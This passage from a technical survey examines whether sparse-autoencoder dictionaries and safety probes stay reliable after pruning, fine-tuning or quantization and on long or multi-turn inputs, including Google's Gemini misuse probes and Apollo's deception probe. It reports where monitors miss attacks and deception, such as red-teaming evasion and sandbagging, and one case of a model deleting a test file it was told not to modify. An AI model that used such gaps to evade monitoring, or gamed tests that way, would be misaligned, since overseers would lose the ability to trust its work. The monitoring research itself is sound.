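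On harmful prompts, the base dictionaries lowered the loss, and recovered loss reached 110%. Instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict the user's words, so the model's loss on a prompt is a poor guide to whether the dictionary preserved what matters. The 110% figure is therefore not evidence of unusually good reconstruction.

Researchers also use base dictionaries to study fine-tuning by comparing latents before and after it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to versions of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four tasks. The paper argues that any change in the latents reflects a genuine shift in the model, because the dictionary stays the same.

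If different latents are active after fine-tuning, the model's activations must have changed, but this doesn't show that the concepts in those latents' explanations became more or less important to the model. The encoder returns some set of latents even when fine-tuning moves activations outside the range the dictionary was trained on. In the fine-tuned Gemma 2B, thousands of latents that had never been active in the base model became active, at a point where the dictionary could no longer reconstruct the activations.

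Setting latents that shifted during fine-tuning to zero can test whether they are tied to a model's abilities, which a list of those latents alone cannot show. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning, which mainly shifted a small subset of latents at layer 25. The paper reports zeroing the most strongly shifted latents, a few at a time, and measuring accuracy on mathematics problems. It concludes that these latents were tied to specific abilities of the model.

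### Pruned models

Compression alters a model to make it smaller or faster. *Pruning* does this by setting a share of the weights to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Another method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products, so a small weight survives if it usually receives a large input.

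Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half of the attention and MLP weights in Gemma 2 2B. They then compared Gemma Scope's dictionaries with new ones that they trained on the pruned model. The explained variance at layer 12 was:

| Site | Gemma Scope dictionary | Dictionary trained on the pruned model |
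|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention output | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| MLP output | 63.1% | 75.0% |

Retraining helped very little in the residual stream, where the Gemma Scope dictionary preserved predictions better than the retrained one, with a loss increase of 0.11 against 0.17. At the MLP output, retraining raised explained variance by 12 percentage points, but the new dictionary was much worse at keeping different facts about a city or a person in separate latents. The losses at that site can't be compared because the model's normal loss was 5.056 in the run with the Gemma Scope dictionary and 3.125 in the run with the retrained one, so something besides the dictionary must have differed.

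Gupte and colleagues also tried pruning the dictionary itself as a low-compute substitute for retraining. Removing a quarter of its weights did almost no harm but also didn't close the gap at the MLP output, where explained variance was 63.3%.

The comparison also uses mismatched training data. Gupte and colleagues assumed that Gemma Scope was trained on The Pile, a mistake that Neuronpedia's dataset field makes easy, and trained their new dictionaries on it to keep the data the same. The two sets of dictionaries therefore differ in both training text and model, and nobody can tell how much of the gap each difference accounts for.

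Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested more levels of pruning and also measured how much the model itself suffered. They report *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of tokens among which the model is in effect choosing. Lower is better. All the dictionaries in this table are Google's originals:

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity | Unexplained variance | Active latents per token |
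|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | Over 1 million | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 489 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 303,290 | 0.533 | 57.9 |

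Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries, at least up to moderate levels. That seems fair for Gemma 2 2B at 30%, where both the model and the reconstruction changed little. (They suspect that a mismatch in context length inflated this model's perplexity even before pruning, so only the relative changes are informative.)

That conclusion doesn't follow for Gemma 3 1B at 50%. Unexplained variance is only 0.024, but with a perplexity of 34,020 the model can no longer predict text usefully, so the dictionary may be accurately reconstructing the activations of a broken model. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in this model probably also contributes to the very low values.

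Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the original and pruned models and counted how many latents had a close counterpart in both. After 30% Wanda pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 67% of latents had one. Rarely active latents survived more often than frequently active ones (85% versus 35%), and the team takes this as a sign that pruning destroys generic information first.

Shared starting values could also explain this result. Fewer than 4% of latents matched between dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting values. The comparison of original and pruned models used a single random seed as the reference, so each pair of dictionaries probably began from the same values. A rarely active latent gets few updates in training and may stay near its starting point in both dictionaries.

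Switching off latents that had survived pruning changed the model's output about as much as switching off latents that had not, so survival didn't indicate importance. The results from both pruning studies also don't extend to models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which Gupte and colleagues leave to future work.

### What a user can infer

Suppose a company fine-tunes Gemma 3 4B on its customer support chats and uses the published dictionary to look for signs of deception in the fine-tuned model. It first measures reconstruction on its own chats, reporting outlier tokens separately and the loss increase in absolute terms. A good score would show that the dictionary still captures most of the activations, but not that the latent labeled "deception" still tracks deception.

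If that latent is active, the company can check whether the label fits by reading the chats on which the latent is most active in its own model. To claim that the latent influences the answers, the company also has to steer with the latent or switch it off. It should also search for other relevant latents in the fine-tuned model, because a list from the base model may miss most of them.

If the latent does not activate, the company has learned very little. Anthropic describes a comparable case in the system card, a published safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to modify test files, but it deleted one. A tool that translates activations into words repeatedly described concern about how a grader would judge the deletion. In its dictionaries, Anthropic found a latent for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the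 translation tool here and suspects that its dictionaries may have been too small to learn such a latent.

A dictionary trained before fine-tuning may also lack the latent a user needs because the model learned the behaviour only during fine-tuning. A company therefore can't rule out deception in the fine-tuned model just because the dictionary shows none, even if its reconstruction score is excellent.

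## Probes left unchanged after a model update

Probes are easier to check than dictionaries because each probe predicts a labelled property, so anyone with the labelled texts can measure its accuracy on a new version of the model. But a team that uses a probe as a safety filter may compress or fine-tune the model without changing the probe. A probe that becomes less accurate as a result is a *stale probe*, and it keeps returning scores as before.

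### How Duan tested frozen probes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often model updates make probes unreliable. It tested two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for four properties: harmful requests, personal information in the text, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal probes use XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person.

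All the probes read the activation of the prompt's last token. For each model and property, Duan fitted probes at six layers, with five probes per layer that differ only in the random subset of training examples. Duan then froze them and applied twelve updates to the models:

- Five kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Three of the five were available only for Qwen.
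- Three LoRA fine-tunes. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices, called an adapter, that the model adds to them. One adapter learned from general instructions, one from refusals of harmful requests, and one from examples of removing personal information.
- The same three adapters merged permanently into the weights.
- One QLoRA fine-tune on safety data. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a model already compressed to 4 bits.

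Two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five random subsets make 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Without the three missing Gemma versions, 2,520 remain.

Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A *large drop* is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUROC ends below 0.70. Probes had to start at 0.75 or higher to be eligible, and all of them did.

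### Which probes went stale

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit or 4-bit (both models) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (Qwen) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (Qwen) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
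| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. When Duan varied the cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, quantization stayed below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning stayed above 35%. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the software applies it.

Part of the gap between the QLoRA and LoRA figures may be due to differences in the training data, because the QLoRA figure comes from safety training alone and the LoRA figure averages three kinds of data.

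The four properties also differed widely:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantized models, which account for a third of all cells but only 16 of the 768 large drops. Among the fine-tuned models, at least 82% of the privacy cells must therefore have had a large drop, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells.

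Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they detect a narrow surface detail, such as a phone number in otherwise ordinary text, and fine-tuning may easily displace the directions that encode it. Two of the seven fine-tuned conditions also retrained how the model handles personal information.

### The signal usually survives

Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations in each of 42 cells. In the median cell, the new probe regained 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated model's activations still separate the two classes, but along a somewhat different direction from the one the old probe uses.

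Retraining a probe may recover less accuracy after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. Their probe reads which of several tasks a prompt has assigned to a given name. The accuracy (not AUROC) of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss.

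The result is weak evidence that training erased some of the information. It comes from a single training run, and refitted probes showed no clear trend on the same model's checkpoints in another measurement that used more names per prompt.

### Predicting drops in advance

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUROC before testing the updated model. The predictor uses only what a team knows beforehand: the kind of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes' averages.

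A simple lookup table predicts fairly well, because it can record that QLoRA usually harms privacy probes. Duan therefore compared the predictor with the best of eight such tables, each time leaving one category out of the training data. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the predictor ranks the cells in exactly the right order.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
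|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The predictor beat the tables by the required margin of 0.05 in every case except the last, where one of the study's two models was left out and the predictor had only the other to learn from. Most users are in this position, since their model won't be one of Duan's two. They would also need hundreds of measured drops to train their own predictor. Duan recommends using one only to decide which probes to retest first, which a company that maintains dozens of them could do.

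### Repair without labels

If fine-tuning has mostly moved the signal, it may be possible to move it back. Duan's method, *label-free realignment*, works as follows:

1. Collect prompts that don't overlap with the test data. They need no labels.
2. Run each prompt through both the original and the updated model, and record the two activations at the probe's layer.
3. Fit a matrix A that turns the updated activation x′ into a close approximation of the original activation x, so that A·x′ ≈ x. One matrix serves every probe at that layer.
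4. From then on, multiply each new activation by A and give the result to the old probe.

The method requires access to the original model, or to activations saved from it.

Duan tested the method on 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111, which included 51 of the 54 privacy cells but only 9 of the 54 refusal cells. The probes got much worse when Duan used a random rotation for A or fitted A to mismatched pairs of activations, so the improvement depends on matching the right activations.

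The criterion for a successful repair was lenient. A repair counted if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90. Typical results were much better than the criterion required. Privacy probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original level.

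### How far Duan's results reach

The 2,520 cells provide less independent evidence than 2,520 separate tests would. The five probes at each layer share a test set and most of their training data, and the merged adapters are nearly exact copies of the unmerged ones. All the fine-tuning results come from four adapters on each of two small models. Duan retrained the safety adapter with other random seeds and got similar drops, but that doesn't show what effect other training data would have.

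The high-stakes probe is a synthetic case, built from templates that describe the same topic with low or high stakes. Excluding it raises the share of fine-tuning cells with large drops to 48% for LoRA and 59% for QLoRA.

The test sets are also small. Each property has at most 1,000 examples, 30% of which are for testing, so a typical test set has about 150 negatives. Recall at a 1% false positive rate therefore depends on the one or two negatives with the highest scores. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, which leaves about 75 for testing, so a single false positive exceeds the 1% rate. Duan reports median losses of 3 to 12 percentage points in this recall, but these figures are too noisy to rank the properties.

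Results from later studies differ on how common large drops are. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained XSTest probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied them to the instruction-tuned versions and to *distilled* versions, which had been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

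These probes still worked even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes were round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep cos θ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees it would keep 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes on the distilled models kept more of the separation than this formula predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't measure.

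The size of a shift therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated random changes of about one degree to the embeddings behind a safety classifier and found that its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, so a team that monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure. Tsatsos measured how far the difference between classes rotated, while Sahoo and colleagues moved individual examples, so the two angles aren't directly comparable.

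In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) applied Duan's criteria to 16 pairs of publicly released models, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version. At the layers they had selected, no probe was stale, and the largest change in AUROC was 0.0058.

Both studies averaged activations over several tokens, while Duan read only the last one. The last token is where the model begins its answer, so fine-tuning may change activations there more than elsewhere. Both also studied general-purpose training, whereas two of Duan's three LoRA adapters had a narrow purpose. The three studies also used different models, prompts and ways of fitting probes, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

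### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim also tested whether a threshold still works after an update. They set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger it, then left it unchanged.

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation leaves AUROC unchanged but increases the false positive rate to about 9%. An update that lowers every score by the same amount also leaves AUROC unchanged, but the false positive rate falls to about 0.04% and the probe misses many more attacks.

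When Mistral-7B was updated from the base to the instruction-tuned model, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. When the instruction-tuned model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and recall fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a team that retested AUROC alone would have approved a filter that now missed most harmful requests.

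Shire and Kim ran 18 tests on the 16 pairs, in two groups of nine. In the first group, nearly all the tests covered an update from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. In the second group, most tests covered an update to a model that already had instruction tuning, and the rate doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differ in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

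A team can reset the threshold without new labels by running its stored harmless prompts through the updated model and picking the score that 1% of them exceed. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the stored prompts have to resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study in which resetting worked only with harmless inputs from the same population as the original ones.

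Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix A, because Duan doesn't say how to fit it. With ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalizes large entries, the false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a rotation, it missed by that much in 13 of the 27. A probe left unchanged after a model update may therefore need realignment to restore its ranking and then a new threshold.

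### Moving a probe to a different model

A user who switches to an unrelated model can't reuse an ordinary probe. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same activation size, so a probe trained on one runs on the other, but its scores are little better than guessing.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each text through its relation to a fixed set of reference texts, or *anchors*. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long vector g(x) and measure its angle to the vector of each anchor a₁ to aₖ:

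r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

With 300 anchors, every model represents a text as 300 angles, however many dimensions the model's activations have. A probe trained on one model's angles can be used on another's, and the only extra step is to run the unlabeled anchors through the new model once.

Bakker and Louizos measured how much of a probe's AUROC above 0.5 remained after they moved the probe to another model. When they picked the source probe that did best on other labelled models, an average of 85% remained for detecting unsafe answers, 88% for predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, and 91% for identifying the right answer to trivia questions.

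Some probes failed completely when transferred to another model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. On Llama-3.2-3B, every transferred probe for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was near chance, although the model's own probe worked well. Trivia probes transferred well to GPT-OSS-20B, so successful transfer for one property is little evidence that probes for another will transfer.

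Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's update test, using XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on refusals. Ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUROC on average, which is surprising because refusal was the most stable property in Duan's test. QLoRA did not consistently cause larger losses than LoRA. Anchored probes lost at most 0.012 on the 7B model and 0.042 on the 3B model.

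Much of that advantage may come from using several layers. The anchored probes combined all six layers, while the ordinary probes each used one. Anchored probes limited to a single layer did worse than ordinary ones in all four tests on the 7B model.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) use a simpler method that is closer to Duan's repair. They run 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, find the rotation that best matches the two sets of activations, and apply it to the probe. They test 30 source-and-target pairs among six models from four families.

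The method works for properties of the prompt. Probes for harmful requests and for the difficulty of mathematics problems kept 94% to 99.5% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5. The method works less well for predicting whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user (sycophancy). AUROC for that task fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The prompts that cause sycophancy often differ between models, so part of the drop comes from old labels that are wrong for the new model.

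Alpman and Altun also compared the rotation with the anchor method. Across four tasks, the rotation's median AUROC was 0.11 higher when both methods used the same kind of probe. More flexible maps matched activations on the 600 sentences better than the rotation did but transferred probes worse. These maps shrink directions in which ordinary sentences vary little, and a probe may depend on those directions. A close match between activations is therefore not evidence that a transferred probe works.

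Retraining is usually better for users who still have the labelled training texts. In these tests, a transferred probe performed about as well as a new one trained on at most 4 labelled examples for XSTest and 57 for mathematics. Alpman and Altun recommend transfer mainly when the original texts have been deleted, are private or belong to another company.

### Which updates should void a stated result

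A model update may void a probe's published AUROC but not its published threshold, or the reverse. Voiding a result means treating it as untested on the updated model, so the probe may still pass when it is tested again.

| Update | Published AUROC | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | Stands after a spot check | Void |
| Merging an adapter with which the probe has already passed | Stands | Stands after a spot check |
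| Any further training, including LoRA, QLoRA, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | Void | Void |
| A new release of the same model | Void | Void |
| A different model | Void, even if the probe was moved | Void |

The threshold no longer counts as validated after quantization, because Duan reported good AUROC results but didn't measure false positive rates at a fixed threshold. The spot check matters most for small models. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, 4-bit quantization lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.036 on the 3B model but only 0.002 on the 7B model.

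The rule for further training is strict, and many probes will pass a retest. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false positive rate stayed within a factor of two in all four post-training steps after a model had learned to follow instructions. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed, yet Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe lost 15 percentage points of accuracy during such training. A user can't tell from the name of a training method which case applies.

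A new release can also change the text that reaches the model. Llama 3.1 adds a default system message that Llama 3 lacked, and Shire and Kim could not separate its effect from that of the new weights. A team that changes its chat template or system message but keeps the same weights should therefore at least recheck the probe's threshold.

If a team can't retest every probe at once, it should start with probes for narrow details such as personal information, and with any probe whose subject overlaps with the new training data. Shire and Kim found that fine-tuning on safety data shifted false positive rates more than the same amount of general training did. A company that fine-tunes its model to refuse more harmful requests should therefore expect to need a new threshold for its harmfulness probe.

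## Probes on inputs unlike their training data

A probe can fail even if nobody updates the model, because users may send inputs unlike those used to train and test the probe. Google DeepMind had this problem with probes that screen prompts to Gemini for cyberattacks, since real prompts can be about a hundred times longer than the training texts. Probes for deception have a further problem because their training examples cover only a small part of what people mean by "deception".

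### Google's misuse probes

Having a second language model read every prompt could double the cost of running a service like Gemini. A probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described the research behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and studied only cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because harmful requests resemble everyday questions from people who defend networks.

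Google hasn't published the probes, so outsiders can't reuse them. But the paper records test conditions in more detail than the cards of most published artifacts do.

Nearly all the training texts were short. The attacks among them had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while Gemini accepts about a million.

### Why averages fail on long inputs

The simplest probes average their scores over all the tokens of a text. An *attention probe* uses a weighted average instead:

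s = Σ aⱼ·uⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Here uⱼ is the score of token j, and zⱼ is a second learned number for that token's relevance. The formula for the weights aⱼ is a softmax, which makes them add up to one.

Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 3 and each harmless token a score of −1, and flags any prompt with a combined score above 0. Every prompt contains 100 harmful tokens. The relevance z is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for harmless ones, so a harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

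| Length of the prompt | Average | Softmax | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.00 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.96 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.94 | 3.00 |

The plain average misses the attack at 10,000 tokens. The softmax catches it at that length but not at 900,000 tokens, where harmless tokens outnumber harmful ones by 9,000 to 1 and a weight of 148 is too small to compensate. The maximum doesn't depend on how much harmless text surrounds the attack.

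Taking the maximum token score causes more false alarms on long inputs. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens has a 0.02% chance of triggering the probe. At 900,000 tokens, the chance is 59%.

Kramár and colleagues tried several designs based on a maximum. Their *MultiMax* probe learns several scores per token, takes the highest value of each score across tokens, and adds these values up. The design they selected for further tests computes a softmax average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. A harmful sentence can fill a whole window, so it usually has more influence than a single odd token.

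### A map of tested conditions

The paper lists which kinds of input Kramár and colleagues used at each stage:

| Kind of input | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions, short | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations, several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary traffic, long | No | No | Yes |
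| Attacks, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks, several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks, long | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks from automated red teaming | No | No | Yes |

Four kinds of input appear only in the test column, so only these test whether the probe generalizes to new kinds of input. A good score on any other kind would show that the probe learned from similar examples.

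Even a row with three "yes" entries involves some change. Kramár and colleagues took the ordinary training traffic from one Google product and the rest from another. They chose the threshold on prompts unrelated to code, then tested it on coding prompts. A threshold that passes this test is more trustworthy than one tested on a random tenth of the training data.

The map also shows where results are missing. It has rows for short and long inputs, but the long ordinary prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, so it has no reported result for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. It has no rows for Gemini's answers because these probes run only on user input.

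The map doesn't show how much training data there was for each "yes". A separate count lists only 41 multi-turn attacks among the 3,175 training examples. It lists no harmless multi-turn conversations, although training included some, according to the map.

### Errors on short, long and multi-turn inputs

The table below gives error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the input. False alarms for multi-turn inputs come from harmless conversations about security, which are harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

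| Classifier | False alarms: short | Long | Multi-turn | Missed attacks: short | Long | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Softmax | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Softmax, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Softmax in training, maximum in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
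| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The averaging probe flagged almost no long inputs, so it missed almost every long attack and raised very few false alarms. A company that monitored only false alarms would have thought the probe was working well.

Testing on inputs like the training data would not have revealed the softmax probe's weakness either. Kramár and colleagues also compared their designs on twelve public datasets, each with training and test texts from the same source, and the softmax probe was among the best.

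Replacing the softmax with a maximum after training caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. The selected probe avoided both failures without training on long texts. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token texts don't fit in the chips' memory.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, and it flagged 11.5% of the harmless security conversations. The 11.5% figure is imprecise because the test set probably had only 61 of these conversations (all the published rates for them are multiples of 1/61), so each one changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

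People trying to evade detection are a bigger problem. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks altered with known jailbreaks but 42% of those from automated red teaming, which uses a model to generate attacks designed to go undetected. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the red-teaming attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

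The paper's summary score for the selected probe, a test error of 2.64%, does not show these differences. It weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a probe can score well and still miss a quarter of the attacks in one category.

A result also applies only to the fitted probe that was tested, because probes of the same design can perform differently. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting values. For one of the maximum-based designs, the test error was 7.6% for the median run, 4.5% for the run that did best on the validation data, and 2.2% for the run that did best on the test data. Someone who rebuilds a probe from its published description therefore can't assume it will have the published error.

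### Handing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can also pass difficult cases to a classifier that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. A language model classifies the prompts that score in between.

Sending about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either one alone. The combination could already beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

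This arrangement helps with borderline scores, but unfamiliar inputs don't always score near the borderline. In the numerical example above, the averaging probe scores a 900,000-token attack at −1.00, the same as a completely harmless text. That is far below the lower threshold, so the prompt would never reach the language model.

The language model is also reliable only on some inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, so a service that relies on it to correct the probe's mistakes on long prompts would still miss many attacks.

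### Apollo's deception probe

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a deception probe that several groups have since retested. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build one:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two different prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person.
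3. Record the activation of every token in the reply except the last five. In the whale example, this cuts the reply off before the word that makes it true or false.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts which prompt came before the reply.

None of the training examples contains a lie that the model came up with itself. The classifier learns to recognize an instruction to be deceptive from its effect on the activations, and Apollo hoped that the same direction would also reveal deception when the model had no such instruction.

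The first results were encouraging, with AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo also reported at least 96% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?*, they found that this recall was too high because of how the released code set the threshold. The code pooled the scores of all tokens from harmless answers and set the threshold at the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. But the probe judges whole answers by their average score, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of answers exceed. With this correction, recall on role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of harmless answers.

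Apollo had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small choice, such as which layer to probe, could change recall considerably. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

### One word, many behaviours

Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets. They also wrote prompt pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and telling a partial truth, and trained a probe with each pair. Five of the ten datasets show how much the AUROC varied:

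| What the model does in the test | Apollo's prompts | Best of the specific prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lies because the prompt asks it to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreads disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Stands by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforms on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about facts it knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The probe detects lies very well when a prompt asks for them, the situation closest to its training data. It is barely better than guessing on sandbagging, where Apollo's original probe scored above 0.96 on a different model. It does worse than guessing on lies told under pressure, so it tends to rank honest answers there as more deceptive than lies.

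AUROC averaged 0.689 over all ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues looked for a single probe that would do better on every dataset, but their best candidate raised the average by only 0.032. Choosing the best specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

The larger gain is partly an artifact of choosing each probe after seeing the test results, since the highest of 16 noisy scores will usually look good. To check for this, the best probe on one half of a dataset was tested on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial tests for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat Apollo's prompts in 12 of 16 cases. So matching the probe to the behaviour helps, but a user who has to choose in advance shouldn't expect the full 0.108 gain.

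Across 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. These shares depend on how much the researchers varied each factor, and they wrote 57 new prompt pairs but tried only three layers. Still, anyone who gets a probe without its training prompts is missing the information that best predicts where it will work.

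### The signal is there, but the probe uses another one

When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the low scores don't mean that the model's activations lack the necessary information.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why a probe doesn't find that information. They trained probes on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. The probes' AUROC was 0.706 for reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging.

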